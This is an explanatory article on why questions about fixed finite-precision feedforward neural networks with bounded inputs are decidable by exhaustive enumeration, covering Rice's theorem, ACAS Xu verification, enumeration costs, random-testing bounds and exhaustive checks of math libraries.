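# Decidability in principle of fixed finite-precision feedforward neural networks

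## What it means for a question about a neural network to be decidable

A neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another by repeated multiplication, addition and a simple non-linear step. Training sets the weights, which are the numbers it multiplies by. Once the weights are fixed, people may want to know whether a network that steers an aircraft ever turns it towards another, or whether a tiny change to a photograph can change the label that an image classifier outputs. Running the network on a sample of inputs can reveal a failure but cannot rule one out. Verification means trying to answer such a question for all inputs at once.

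Computability theory is the branch of mathematical logic that studies which problems algorithms can solve. It grew out of work by Alonzo Church, Kurt Gödel, Alan Turing and others in the 1930s. Some of its best-known theorems show that no algorithm can answer certain questions about what programs do. A neural network is a program, but whether these theorems apply to it depends on details such as how many different inputs it can receive and how the computer stores its numbers.

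### Families of questions

A decision problem is an infinite family of yes-or-no questions of the same form. For example, "Is n prime?" is a decision problem with one question for each natural number n, and "Is 91 prime?" is one of those questions. A decision problem is decidable if a single algorithm always halts with the right answer to every question in the family, and undecidable if no algorithm does. It is semi-decidable if an algorithm confirms every yes answer in finite time but may run forever when the answer is no.

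Decidability is a useful concept only for families of questions. Any single yes-or-no question, however hard, is trivially decidable because one of the two programs "print yes" and "print no" answers it correctly, even if nobody knows which. Course notes from Harvey Mudd College likewise warn that "decidable" applies to families of tasks that an algorithm handles in a uniform way. The question "is this particular network safe?" is therefore trivially decidable, but that doesn't help anyone find the answer. The interesting family contains a question for every network and every requirement that someone might impose on it.

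The standard example of an undecidable problem is the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program eventually stops on a given input. The usual proof, which goes back to Turing, assumes that some program H answers every such question correctly. A programmer could then write a second program, D, that reads the text of a program p and uses H to find out whether p halts when given its own text as input. D loops forever if H's answer is yes and stops if it is no. When D runs on its own text, it halts exactly if it does not halt, which is a contradiction, so H cannot exist. The halting problem is still semi-decidable, since anyone can run the program and wait for it to stop.

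The halting problem is undecidable as a family of questions, but some individual cases can still be answered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* (2004) gives the example of a program that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem and halts if it finds one. For more than three centuries, no mathematician could tell whether such a program would halt. Then Andrew Wiles proved the theorem, which means the program runs forever.

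Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved that if some programs compute something with a given property and others do not, then no algorithm can decide for every program whether what that program computes has the property. The theorem requires that "every program" include all programs in a general-purpose language, even those that may never halt.

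Rice proved that his theorem also holds for functions that have a value at every argument, so it covers programs that always halt. A small construction shows why one should expect this. Given any program M and its input, we can build a second program that takes a number n, runs M for n steps, and outputs 1 if M has stopped by then and 0 otherwise. The second program halts on every n, but deciding whether it *ever* outputs 1 means solving the halting problem for M. The difficulty is that n has infinitely many possible values. If n has to be below a million, we can run the second program on each of the million values and look at the outputs. Rice remarked that there would be "special methods for particular functions", and running the program on every input is such a method for programs that always halt and have only finitely many inputs.

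### The network and the requirement

A feedforward network passes its input once through a fixed sequence of layers, with no loop. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, write the rule for layer i as

$$V_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_i V_{i-1} + B_i), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x).$$

Here $V_{i-1}$ is the list of values from the previous layer, $W_i$ is a matrix of weights and $B_i$ is a list of constants, the biases. ReLU, short for "rectified linear unit", acts on each entry separately: it passes a positive number through unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. (The last layer often leaves the ReLU out, so that outputs can be negative.)

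Suppose a network has one input x and two hidden nodes, which compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and its output is the first minus the second. For x = 3, the hidden nodes hold 3 and 0 and the output is 3. For x = −3, they hold 0 and 3 and the output is −3. The network copies its input, but through a different node for positive and negative numbers. Larger networks have hundreds or billions of such branches, and Katz and colleagues attribute the difficulty of verification to them. However, the branches don't change how long the computation takes. The layer sizes determine the number of multiplications and additions, whatever the input, so the evaluation always ends.

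The test case was a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It consists of 45 networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has five inputs: the distance to the intruding aircraft, the angle to it, its relative heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. Each network also has six hidden layers, with 300 ReLU nodes in total, and five outputs, which are scores for the advisories "clear of conflict", "weak left", "weak right", "strong left" and "strong right". The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

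A specification is a computable test for which input-output pairs are acceptable. One of the specifications that Katz and colleagues checked requires a "strong right" turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. Written out, it covers the inputs in this region:

| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Distance to intruder | 250 to 400 feet |
| Angle to intruder, counter-clockwise from own heading | 0.2 to 0.4 radians |
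| Intruder's heading relative to own | −3.141592 to −3.136592 radians |
| Own speed | 100 to 400 feet per second |
| Intruder's speed | 0 to 400 feet per second |

An input-output pair passes the test if the input lies outside the region or if "strong right" has the lowest of the five scores. A specification only needs to define a test like this. This one does not refer to collisions, and whether a strong right turn keeps the aircraft apart is a separate question.

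*The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) defines the family of questions precisely. Each question is whether a given network has an input that meets a given set of input constraints and produces an output that meets a given set of output constraints. To check the "strong right" rule in this form, one uses the region described above as the input constraint and a failure of the rule as the output constraint. If every output constraint has to be a list of linear inequalities that all hold together, the check takes four queries, one for each of the other advisories that "strong right" can lose to. The rule holds if the answer to all four is no.

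### Numbers in a fixed number of bits

The layer formula is written the same way whether $V$ and $W$ contain arbitrary real numbers or numbers stored in a computer, but a running system can use only stored numbers. A format with b bits has $2^b$ bit patterns, so it can represent at most $2^b$ different values. A finite-precision network stores its inputs, weights and all intermediate values in such formats.

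Fixed-point numbers are the simpler kind. In the definition that Alsmann and colleagues use, a format with b bits, f of them for the fractional part, contains the numbers $n/2^f$ for every integer n from $-2^{b-1}$ to $2^{b-1}-1$. With b = 8 and f = 4, the format has 256 values, evenly spaced from −8 to 7.9375 in steps of 1/16. Exact results often fall between these values. For example, 0.3125 is in this format, but its square, 0.09765625, is not, and rounding to the nearest value gives 0.125. Sums can also fall outside the range, as 7 + 7 does, so the format needs an overflow rule, such as substituting the largest available value.

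Floating-point numbers work like scientific notation. An ordinary one has the form

$$(-1)^s \cdot \left(1 + \frac{k}{2^p}\right) \cdot 2^E,$$

where s is a sign bit, the whole number k takes p bits, and the exponent E comes from a limited range. The smallest format in common use is tiny enough to list in full. E2M1 has a sign bit, two exponent bits and one bit for k. *Deciding Scale Placement in MXFP4 Dot Products with Integer Arithmetic* (2026) lists its sixteen codes: 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 and ±6, with separate codes for +0 and −0. Sixteen patterns therefore give fifteen distinct numbers, which is why the bound is "at most" $2^b$. The gaps widen as the numbers grow. A four-bit integer format, like the one that *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* (2025) defines for comparison, can also have fifteen values but spaces them evenly from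 −7 to 7.

Those fifteen numbers are too few to be of much use alone, so practical systems attach a scale to each block of them. In the MXFP4 format, 32 four-bit numbers share one eight-bit power of two, and several chip makers have built support for it into their hardware, according to *Is Finer Better?* (2026). The scale gives a block a huge range, but the number of possible blocks is still finite. A block takes 32 × 4 + 8 = 136 bits, so it can hold at most $2^{136}$ different contents. The same counting applies before and after quantisation, the conversion of a network to a low-precision format, because the 32-bit floating-point format that many networks use in training also has finitely many codes ($2^{32}$, a little over four billion).

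Rounding happens after nearly every operation, and the order of operations can affect the result. The deployed function (the one the software and hardware actually compute) can therefore differ from the real-valued model (the idealised network in exact arithmetic).

### Inputs of bounded size

Finite precision limits each number to finitely many values, but the set of possible inputs is finite only if the length of an input is also bounded. A sensor vector has a fixed length, so n readings of b bits each allow at most $2^{nb}$ inputs. An image of fixed width and height, with three eight-bit colour values per pixel, is a longer vector of the same kind.

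Text inputs need an explicit length limit. A language model takes tokens as input, which are whole-number codes for words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, in a window of at most L tokens. With V tokens in the vocabulary, there are $V + V^2 + \dots + V^L$ possible non-empty windows. Computing the scores for the next token from one window is a feedforward computation on a bounded input. Generating a whole reply takes repeated passes, because the program adds each new token to the window and runs the network again.

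A bounded range can still contain infinitely many inputs. In the real-valued model, the "strong right" region does, because there are infinitely many real distances between 250 and 400 feet. Katz and colleagues reason about networks in that model, and count it as an advantage that their method can rule out irregularities between any chosen set of sample points. The deployed function takes floating-point inputs, so it has no possible inputs between two neighbouring floating-point numbers.

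### Difficulty among decidable problems

Decidable problems differ greatly in how much work they take. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* gives the example of trial division, which finds the factors of any whole number by testing possible divisors in turn. The method always ends, but in its simplest form, each extra binary digit in the number doubles the work. Complexity theorists measure how work grows with the length of the question, and roughly speaking, they consider a method feasible if its work grows no faster than a fixed power of that length (polynomial growth).

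Three classes of decision problem matter for networks. NP contains the problems whose yes-answers have short proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time. coNP contains the problems whose no-answers have such proofs. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes.

The question "Does some input make this network break its specification?" has the form of an NP problem, because a bad input can be verified by running the network on it once and checking the result against the specification. "Does every input pass?" is the complementary question and has the form of a coNP problem. One bad input quickly proves that the answer is no, but there is no equally obvious short proof of a yes. Every problem in P, NP or coNP is decidable, so membership in any of these classes concerns how much computation a problem needs.

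### A finite table in compressed form

A network with fixed weights, finite precision and bounded input has finitely many possible inputs, and a given deterministic implementation assigns one output to each. In principle, someone could list every input with its output.

ACAS Xu is a literal case of this, though its designers began with a table of scores, which was too large for current avionics. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) describes how they trained networks to approximate it. According to Katz and colleagues, the table took over 2 gigabytes, and the 45 networks that could replace it take less than 3 megabytes. While checking a rule about what should follow a "weak left" advisory, Katz and colleagues found an input on which a network disagreed with the original table.

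Each network also has its own table, which it matches exactly because the table records what the network computes. If the five inputs are 32-bit numbers, this table has up to $2^{160}$ rows, far more than the designers' original table and too many to write out, but still finitely many. The claim to examine is that a fixed finite-precision feedforward network with bounded input is a finite table in compressed form, and that one algorithm can therefore answer every checkable question about the inputs and outputs of every such network.

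## How checking every input decides any input-output property

The claim can be proved by running the network on every possible input and testing each output. The rest of this section explains which conditions the proof needs, which other questions it covers, and why Rice's theorem does not contradict it.

### The exhaustion theorem

Let D be a finite set of inputs that some program can list from beginning to end. Let N be a program that halts on every input in D and always gives the same output for the same input. Let S be a specification, written as a program that takes an input and an output, always halts, and returns "acceptable" or "unacceptable". Then a single algorithm, given any such D, N and S, halts and correctly reports whether S returns "acceptable" for every pair (x, N(x)) with x in D.

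The algorithm is a loop:

```
for each x in D:
    y = N(x)
    if S(x, y) is "unacceptable":
        stop and report "no", with x as a counterexample
report "yes"
```

The loop ends because it has at most |D| rounds, where |D| is the number of inputs in D, and N and S both halt in every round. A "no" is correct because N produced an unacceptable output on x, and a "yes" is correct because every input passed.

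If one evaluation of the network takes time $t_N$ and one test takes time $t_S$, the loop takes at most about $|D| \cdot (t_N + t_S)$. It needs little memory because it can discard each output after testing it. It keeps only the current evaluation and a counter that records which input comes next. For five 32-bit inputs, the counter takes only 20 bytes. The loop is therefore enough to place the problem in PSPACE, as long as one evaluation and one test fit in polynomial memory. Running time is the main obstacle because it doubles with every extra input bit.

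A feedforward network always halts, and if its software makes random choices, we can treat the random seed as one more input. The condition on S excludes requirements that nobody has a test for, such as "the advice is wise".

The condition on D is also necessary. The earlier example of running a program for n steps showed that guaranteed halting is not enough if n can be any natural number. Another such question is whether a function ever takes the value 0, given a program for it that uses only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start. Matos (2016), in *Primitive recursive functions versus partial recursive functions*, asked which restrictions would make this question decidable. One kind of restriction applies a fixed function g to the input first. If g has only finitely many possible values, the original function receives only finitely many numbers, and a loop can try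 them all.

In *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, Jia and Rinard (2021) trained two networks on a collision-avoidance task modelled on ACAS Xu, then added a first layer that rounds each of the five sensor readings to the nearest value on a grid. The grid has 32 × 41 × 41 × 4 × 4 = 860,672 points, and a single processor core evaluated the larger network on all of them in under a second. The same pass can check one or more specifications of the form "if the input satisfies P, then the output satisfies R", though testing P and R takes additional time.

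A sensor reading inside the region P may round to a grid point outside it, so checking only the grid points in P could miss a failure. Jia and Rinard therefore include every grid point that a reading in P rounds to. They also point out that the loop only needs a way to run the network. It works for unusual architectures without new theory, and it can use the same implementation that will run in the aircraft, in which case floating-point error cannot make the answer wrong.

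### A network with sixteen inputs

Here is a case small enough to check by hand. The inputs a and b are whole numbers from 0 to 3, and the network computes

$$N(a, b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b) + \mathrm{ReLU}(b - a).$$

The specification requires the output to be at least 2 whenever a and b differ by at least 2. Ten of the sixteen inputs pass automatically because a and b differ by less than 2. This table lists the other six, with the two ReLU terms and their sum in ordinary arithmetic and in arithmetic modulo 4.

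| a, b | Ordinary arithmetic | Modulo 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 2 | 0 + 2 = 2 | 2 + 2 = 0 |
| 0, 3 | 0 + 3 = 3 | 1 + 3 = 0 |
| 1, 3 | 0 + 2 = 2 | 2 + 2 = 0 |
| 2, 0 | 2 + 0 = 2 | 2 + 2 = 0 |
| 3, 0 | 3 + 0 = 3 | 3 + 1 = 0 |
| 3, 1 | 2 + 0 = 2 | 2 + 2 = 0 |

In ordinary arithmetic, at least one of the two terms is always 0, and the output is the distance between a and b. All six inputs pass, so the loop returns "yes".

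If the computer stores every number in two bits and lets results wrap around, it does arithmetic modulo 4, so 4 becomes 0 and −1 becomes 3. This system has no negative numbers, so ReLU never changes anything. The two terms are then a − b and b − a, which always cancel. The output is therefore 0 for all sixteen inputs, and the specification fails on all six inputs it applies to. A loop that starts with (0, 0), (0, 1), (0, 2) stops at the third input and reports it as a counterexample.

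The failure comes from the overflow rule, not from using only two bits. Suppose the computer uses the same formula and still stores only the numbers 0 to 3, but replaces any result below 0 with 0 and any result above 3 with 3. For a = 3 and b = 1, the terms are 2 and 0, and the output is 2. This version gives the correct distance on all sixteen inputs, so the specification holds.

For this reason, Alsmann and colleagues treat the arithmetic as part of the function that a quantised network computes. In their fixed-point definition, each operation $\circ$ rounds the exact result by a rule r and then applies an overflow rule o, giving $o(r(x \circ y))$. The N in the exhaustion theorem must be the network together with these rules. S is a separate program and should not apply them by accident. If the test for "a and b differ by at least 2" also wrapped around, it could compute 0 − 3 as 1 and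 wrongly skip that input.

### Comparing inputs and counting failures

The specifications so far apply to one input at a time, but many useful requirements compare the network's outputs on different inputs. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, writes several of these requirements as logical formulas about networks on the real numbers. On a finite set D, each formula can be checked with a loop or a few nested loops.

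Robustness means that small changes to an input never change the class with the highest score. Bollig measures the size of a change by adding up the changes to all the coordinates. The obvious check compares each input with every input close enough to it. Checking whether two networks are equivalent takes less computation, since one loop can run both networks on each input and compare the results. As a practical use, Bollig mentions that a small network can safely replace a large one if both always pick the same class. In the example above, the loop would show that the wrap-around version and the correct version agree on only four inputs, the ones with a = b.

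Some properties that compare inputs can be checked without comparing every pair. Bollig's fairness condition requires a loan decision to be the same for any two applicants who differ only in sensitive features such as gender. For each combination of the other features, the loop can store the decision for the first applicant and compare the rest with it. Monotonicity means that raising an input never lowers the output. On a full grid of inputs, it's enough to check steps from one grid value to the next, because any larger rise is a series of such steps. If the order of an input's entries should not matter, the loop can compare the output for each input with the output for its sorted version.

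| Property | Evaluations needed, at most |
|---|---|
| One-input specification | $\lvert D\rvert$ |
| Equivalence of two networks | $\lvert D\rvert$ for each network |
| Fairness | $\lvert D\rvert$ |
| Order of the inputs does not matter | $2\lvert D\rvert$ |
| Monotonicity in n inputs | $(n+1)\lvert D\rvert$ |
| Robustness, with at most k inputs near any given one | $(k+1)\lvert D\rvert$ |
| No two inputs share an output | $\lvert D\rvert^2$ |
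| Each of m output values occurs | $m\lvert D\rvert$ |

These figures assume that the loop stores almost nothing. With enough memory to keep every output, $\lvert D\rvert$ evaluations would suffice for any single-network property in the table, but that means writing out the huge table of outputs that the loop was meant to avoid.

The last row has a different logical form from the others. "Each output value occurs" means that *for all* outputs y *there exists* an input x with N(x) = y. This difference matters on unbounded inputs. For the always-halting functions that Matos studied, a search can confirm that two arguments share a value, but no algorithm can confirm every case in which no two do. No algorithm can confirm every case in which all values occur, or every case in which some value is missing. With finitely many inputs and outputs, two nested loops decide both questions. More generally,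 checking a property that uses "for all" and "there exists" a total of k times over D, in any order, takes k nested loops and at most $\lvert D\rvert^k$ combinations.

To count failures, the loop adds one to a tally at each failure instead of stopping at the first, so it must always check every input. For the sixteen-input network, the tally is 0 in ordinary arithmetic and 6 in arithmetic modulo 4. Dividing the tally by |D| gives the exact probability of failure when all inputs are equally likely. Jia and Rinard report a figure of this kind. Their smaller network recommends the same action as the original lookup table on 96.87% of the table's entries, and the larger one on 98.54%.

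### Where the proof of Rice's theorem breaks down

This does not conflict with Rice's theorem, even though "gives acceptable outputs on every input" is a property of what a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't. The theorem's proof shows why.

Suppose an algorithm could decide, for every program, whether it outputs 0 on every input. For any program M, we can write a program T that runs M and outputs 0 if M halts. T then outputs 0 on every input if M halts, and never outputs anything if M runs forever. Applying the algorithm to T would reveal whether M halts, which no algorithm can do in general. The same argument works for any property that Rice's theorem covers, with a suitable replacement for "outputs 0".

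The trick requires T to run for as long as M does, and a feedforward network can't do that. It performs a fixed number of operations, so at best it could imitate the first few steps of M before producing an output. Suppose a network can imitate five steps and outputs 1 if M has stopped by then. Deciding what this network outputs only tells us whether M stops within five steps. The LessWrong article *Rice's theorem* uses this question as an example of something we can find out about any program, by running it for five steps. A larger network can imitate more steps, but never an unlimited number.

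Choosing the network after the fact doesn't get around this. The proof needs an algorithm that constructs, from the text of M, a network that outputs 1 if M halts and 0 if it doesn't. One of the two constant networks does this for every M, but an algorithm that produced the right one would already have to solve the halting problem.

Programs that always halt but accept infinitely many possible inputs fall between these cases. Rice's theorem in its usual form is false for them, as Matos notes. For example, some of these programs return 0 on input 0 and others don't, and one run is enough to decide which. Rice's version for functions defined at every argument is consistent with this, because there the algorithm may receive any program and must also work out whether it always halts. *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions* (Hoyrup, 2015) characterises the properties that remain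 decidable when a programming language guarantees halting. The basic ones either fix the function's values at finitely many arguments or limit how complex its sequence of values can be, and both take only finitely many checks. If a function has only finitely many arguments, a finite table of values can describe it completely, and any property of it amounts to a finite list of acceptable tables.

### One algorithm for every network

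Some statements about decidability are true for a reason so trivial that they are useless. A single yes-or-no question is always decidable in this trivial sense, and *Projected Entangled Pair States* (2018) extends the point to any finite number of questions. For ν questions there are $2^\nu$ possible lists of answers, and for each list there is a program that looks up the answers in it. One of those programs gives the correct answer to all ν questions.

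This applies to neural networks of any fixed size. A layout with 1,000 four-bit weights allows at most $2^{4000}$ different networks, so there are at most $2^{4000}$ questions about whether a network meets one fixed specification. Verification of these networks would therefore be decidable even if nobody knew how to verify one.

The exhaustion theorem gives an explicit program, a loop that checks every possible input. The same program works for every network, number format and input length. We can compute a limit on its running time before starting it, because n inputs of b bits each give at most $2^{nb}$ rounds. When the loop finishes, the record of its run is a proof of the answer, which anyone with enough time could check line by line.

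Rice's theorem, like the undecidability of the halting problem, does not rule out answers in particular cases. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) gives NP-completeness as an example. No algorithm can recognise it in general, but mathematicians have proved that many particular problems are NP-complete.

### All sizes at once

The loop can check a network of any size, but there may be no algorithm that settles a question about networks of *all* sizes. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved a similar limit in 1950 for sentences of first-order logic, which use "for all", "there exists", "and", "or" and "not" to describe objects and the relations between them. A finite structure is a finite set of objects with a table for each relation. Nested loops can check whether a sentence is true in a given finite structure, and there are only finitely many structures of each size to check.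 But Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can take any sentence and decide whether it is true in *some* finite structure, of any size.

The proof turns each program M into a sentence that describes a record of M running and stopping. The objects are ordered, and they represent both moments in time and memory cells. The relations record what each cell contains and what state M is in at each moment. The sentence requires the record to start correctly, follow M's rules from each moment to the next, and reach a halting state. Some finite structure satisfies the sentence exactly if M halts.

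The problem is still semi-decidable, because a search through larger and larger finite structures will eventually find one that satisfies the sentence, if one exists. If none exists, the search never ends. If we could compute from each sentence a size beyond which we didn't need to look, we could decide the problem by checking every structure up to that size. Trakhtenbrot's theorem therefore implies that no program can compute such a limit.

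Suppose a program takes a number k and writes out a network $N_k$. For example, it could run another program M for k steps, then write out a network that always outputs 1 if M has stopped and always outputs 0 if it hasn't. Checking every input can verify any one of these networks, but no algorithm can decide, for every network-generating program, whether all its networks always output 0, because that would solve the halting problem. A guarantee for the whole infinite sequence needs a general argument, such as a proof by induction on k, and no method finds one in every case where the guarantee is true.

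Poonen (2012), in *Undecidable problems*, describes a version of this with coloured tiles. Trial and error can determine whether a few kinds of square tile with coloured edges can fill an n × n square with matching colours wherever tiles meet. Robert Berger proved that no algorithm can decide, for every set of tiles, whether they can fill the entire plane.

Shiraishi (2026), in *Frustration-freeness is decidable but unprovable*, used such tiles to prove a result about quantum systems on an L × L grid, where each pair of neighbours contributes a term to the energy. A system is frustration-free if a single state minimises all of these terms at once. Linear algebra can settle this for any one L, but it is harder to tell whether it holds for every L. Shiraishi proved that for each fixed d, the number of basic states available at each grid point, there is a cutoff L(d) such that any system with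 that d that is frustration-free at the cutoff size is frustration-free at every size. The question is therefore decidable for each d separately. But no algorithm can compute a valid cutoff for every d, so no single algorithm decides the question for all d. Shiraishi also constructs a particular system that is frustration-free, although this cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics if they are consistent.

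Exhaustive checking of a network also has a cutoff, which is the number of possible inputs. Unlike L(d), this cutoff is easy to compute from the number format and the input length.

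## What exhaustive checking costs and where it has been done

A network with d inputs of b bits each has $2^{bd}$ possible inputs, usually an enormous number. This table shows how long checking them all would take on a computer that evaluates the network a billion times a second.

| Input | Possible inputs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One 32-bit number | $2^{32} \approx 4.3 \times 10^9$ | 4 seconds |
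| Five 8-bit numbers | $2^{40} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{12}$ | 18 minutes |
| Two 32-bit numbers | $2^{64} \approx 1.8 \times 10^{19}$ | 585 years |
| Five 32-bit numbers | $2^{160} \approx 1.5 \times 10^{48}$ | $5 \times 10^{31}$ years |
| Image of 28 × 28 pixels, 8 bits each | $2^{6272} \approx 10^{1888}$ | over $10^{1871}$ years |
| Prompt of 1,000 tokens, vocabulary of 100,000 | $10^{5000}$ | over $10^{4983}$ years |

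Faster hardware helps little. A computer a billion times faster could check inputs about 30 bits longer in the same time, which is less than one extra 32-bit number. Storing each input in fewer bits helps far more, as the two rows for five numbers show.

Network size matters less, because the total computation grows only in proportion to it. A network with a billion weights needs about two billion operations per evaluation. Hardware that does $10^{15}$ operations a second could run it on every value of one 32-bit input in under three hours. Quantising the weights reduces the computation needed for each evaluation but leaves the number of inputs unchanged.

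Even narrower questions can be too large to check exhaustively. Suppose we only want to know whether changing a few pixels of one particular 28 × 28 image can change its label. At a billion network runs per second, checking all 199,920 ways to change one pixel takes a fraction of a millisecond. Checking all changes to two pixels takes 20 seconds, three takes 15 days, and four takes about 2,100 years. If every pixel can stay the same or move up or down by one brightness level, there are $3^{784} \approx 10^{374}$ versions of the image. For prompts, checking every sequence of two tokens at the same speed would take 10 seconds, three tokens would take 12 days, and four would take over 3,000 years, but no large language model runs that fast.

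### A lower bound for methods that only run the network

If a method can only run the network and look at its outputs, it must try every input before it reports that all inputs pass, or it will sometimes be wrong. It can skip only those inputs for which the specification accepts any output, so choosing inputs cleverly doesn't help in the worst case. Suppose such a method reports that every input passes for a network N without trying some input a, where some output would be unacceptable. Let N′ be a network that gives the same outputs as N everywhere except at a, where its output is unacceptable. The method gets the same outputs from N′ as from N, so it tries the same inputs and wrongly reports that every input passes for N′ too.

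This proof assumes that a feedforward network like N′ exists, and one is easy to build. If an input x is a whole number, the expression

$$s_a(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - a + 1) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - a) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - a - 1)$$

is 1 when x = a and 0 at every other whole number. With n inputs, we can add up one such expression for each, subtract n − 1, and apply ReLU again. The result is 1 at the single point where every input has its chosen value and 0 everywhere else. Adding a large multiple of it to one of N's outputs spoils the network at exactly that point. The construction takes 3n + 1 extra nodes, plus a few to carry values through any remaining layers. For five inputs, about sixteen extra nodes are enough to hide one failure among $10^{48}$ inputs.

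Choosing inputs at random doesn't avoid the bound. If a method tries q inputs at random, some input has at most a q/|D| chance of being tried. To be 95% sure of finding a single failure wherever it is, the method has to try at least 95% of all inputs.

The bound applies only to confirming by enumeration that a property holds for every input. If the property fails, one counterexample is enough, and the search may find it early. Methods that analyze the weights have their own worst case.

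### What random tests can show

Random testing is good at a different task, which is estimating how often a network fails. If it fails on a fraction p of inputs, then k independent random tests all pass with probability

$$(1 - p)^k \le e^{-pk}.$$

The right-hand side falls to 5% when pk reaches ln 20, which is about 3. After k tests without a failure, we can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/k. This bound does not depend on the size of the input space, so the method works as well for images and text as for five sensor readings.

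However, the bound never reaches zero. A million tests without a failure still allow a failure rate of three in a million, which for five 32-bit inputs is about $4 \times 10^{42}$ failing inputs. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) argues for proofs in avionics and medical software because a test verifies one input, not the whole set of admissible ones.

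Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (*Spec2Weights*, 2026) measured how often random tests miss an error. They took small networks that were correct on every input of a stated set and changed one weight at a time. This produced 567 networks that were no longer exactly correct. Tests on 20,000 random inputs missed the errors in 42 of them (7.4%). This is unsurprising, since passing 20,000 random tests only bounds a network's failure rate at about 0.015%.

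The 3/k rule also holds only for inputs drawn the same way as the tests. Another network that Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied computes shortest distances in a graph whose edges have lengths from 1 to 5. It passed every test on graphs of up to 200 nodes, but it is wrong whenever the true distance is above 4,096. A shortest path in a 200-node graph has at most 199 edges, so its length is at most 995, and no test on graphs of that size could have revealed the error.

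### Rounding the inputs first

If the input space is too large to check, one can change the system to shrink it. Jia and Rinard put a rounding layer in front of their collision-avoidance networks, which left only 860,672 grid points to check.

On one processor core, the smaller network (five hidden layers of 50 nodes) processed all the inputs in 0.384 seconds, and the larger one (seven hidden layers of 100 nodes) took 0.866 seconds. That is about a million evaluations a second, so reaching the billion a second assumed above would take roughly a thousand such cores.

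Verifiers that analyse a network's internal computation were much slower at the time. According to Jia and Rinard, the first verifier to settle four of the ACAS Xu properties within ten minutes each needed 1.7 hours for another. They compared enumeration with ReluVal, a verifier that tracks ranges of values through the layers and ran on several cores, using a property that takes many verifiers the longest to check. The property requires a "strong left" advisory when an intruder is 2,000 to 7,000 feet away in a certain direction, even if the previous advisory was "weak right".

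| Method | Smaller network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| ReluVal | 0.622 s | 171 s |
| The 60 grid points in the property's region | 0.002 s | 0.002 s |
| All 860,672 grid points | 0.384 s | 0.866 s |

ReluVal took 275 times as long on the larger network as on the smaller one. The full enumeration took a little over twice as long on the larger network, because the network affects its running time only through the time each evaluation takes.

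The count of 60 omits 30 points that the check, as Jia and Rinard define it, also needs. It includes only grid points inside the region, whose angles run from −0.4 to −0.14 radians, but a reading of −0.4 rounds to −0.471, which is outside. The extra points make no practical difference to the time, and the pass over the whole grid already includes them.

More importantly, the two methods check different systems. ReluVal analyses the original network on all readings in the region. Enumeration checks the network with the rounding layer in front, so its result holds only if the aircraft uses that layer too. The layer adds about 2% to the running time. It also gives every reading the advice for the nearest grid point, which removes the intermediate scores between grid points. The grid angles are 9 degrees apart, so rounding can shift an intruder's apparent direction by up to 4.5 degrees, or about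 550 feet sideways for an intruder 7,000 feet away.

The enumeration cannot show whether such errors are acceptable. For this, Jia and Rinard rely on simulations by the designers of the original networks, in which looking up the nearest entry in the score table gave effective advice. They also note that the grid can be finer than the table. Halving the spacing for all five inputs would multiply the work by 32, and checking the larger network would then take about 28 seconds. With a grid ten times finer in every input, it would take about a day.

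These results concern networks modelled on ACAS Xu, not the prototype itself. For regulatory reasons, the designers could not release their training data, so Jia and Rinard generated a table with the designers' open-source software and trained their own networks on it.

### Mathematical functions on every 32-bit input

Some of the largest completed checks are of programs that compute functions such as logarithms, exponentials and sines. Like the networks here, these programs perform a fixed computation on an input with a fixed number of bits. Many take one 32-bit number, the case that takes four seconds to check in the first table.

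The usual specification for such a program is correct rounding, which means the output must equal the exact mathematical value rounded to the number format. When Lim and Nagarakatte (2021) took up the problem in *RLIBM-32*, widely used libraries still gave wrong results for some inputs. An earlier version of their method had produced correct functions for 16-bit formats, which have only 65,536 inputs.

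The method approximates a function with polynomials. For each input x, a slow high-precision program supplies the correct result. From that, the method computes an interval [l, h] of 64-bit numbers that all round to this result. The polynomial P then has to satisfy

$$l \le P(x) \le h$$

for every x. These are linear constraints on the coefficients of P, but 32-bit inputs produce more than a billion of them, and the available solvers could handle a few thousand. Lim and Nagarakatte therefore fit a polynomial to a sample of the inputs and then test it on all of them. They add the failures to the sample and fit again. If no polynomial works, they split the range and treat each part separately. For sin(πx), about 800 million inputs need a polynomial, and trigonometric identities reduce these to 110 million distinct cases. A final check runs the finished function on the entire input domain.

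Exhaustive checking was thus part of building these functions, and the counterexamples became new data to fit. The resulting functions were also faster than the existing libraries. *RLibm-MultiRound* (Park, Kim and Nagarakatte, 2025) extended the approach to all four standard rounding modes, the rules for choosing between the two nearest representable numbers. Its functions give correctly rounded results for all inputs, whichever mode the surrounding program uses.

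Testers of mathematical functions can check every input when it is 32 bits long, but at 64 bits they use other methods. *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions in Julia* (2025) describes a comparison of many libraries that tested 32-bit functions of one variable on every input. For 32-bit functions of two variables and for wider formats, the testers searched for bad inputs instead. *Ziv* (2026) presents a programming language for writing correctly rounded functions on formats of 64 bits or more, where exhaustive testing is infeasible. The need for other kinds of proof may soon grow, because the current floating-point standard only recommends correct rounding for these functions, while the next version, due in 2029, is expected to require it for the core ones.

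### Small networks checked in full

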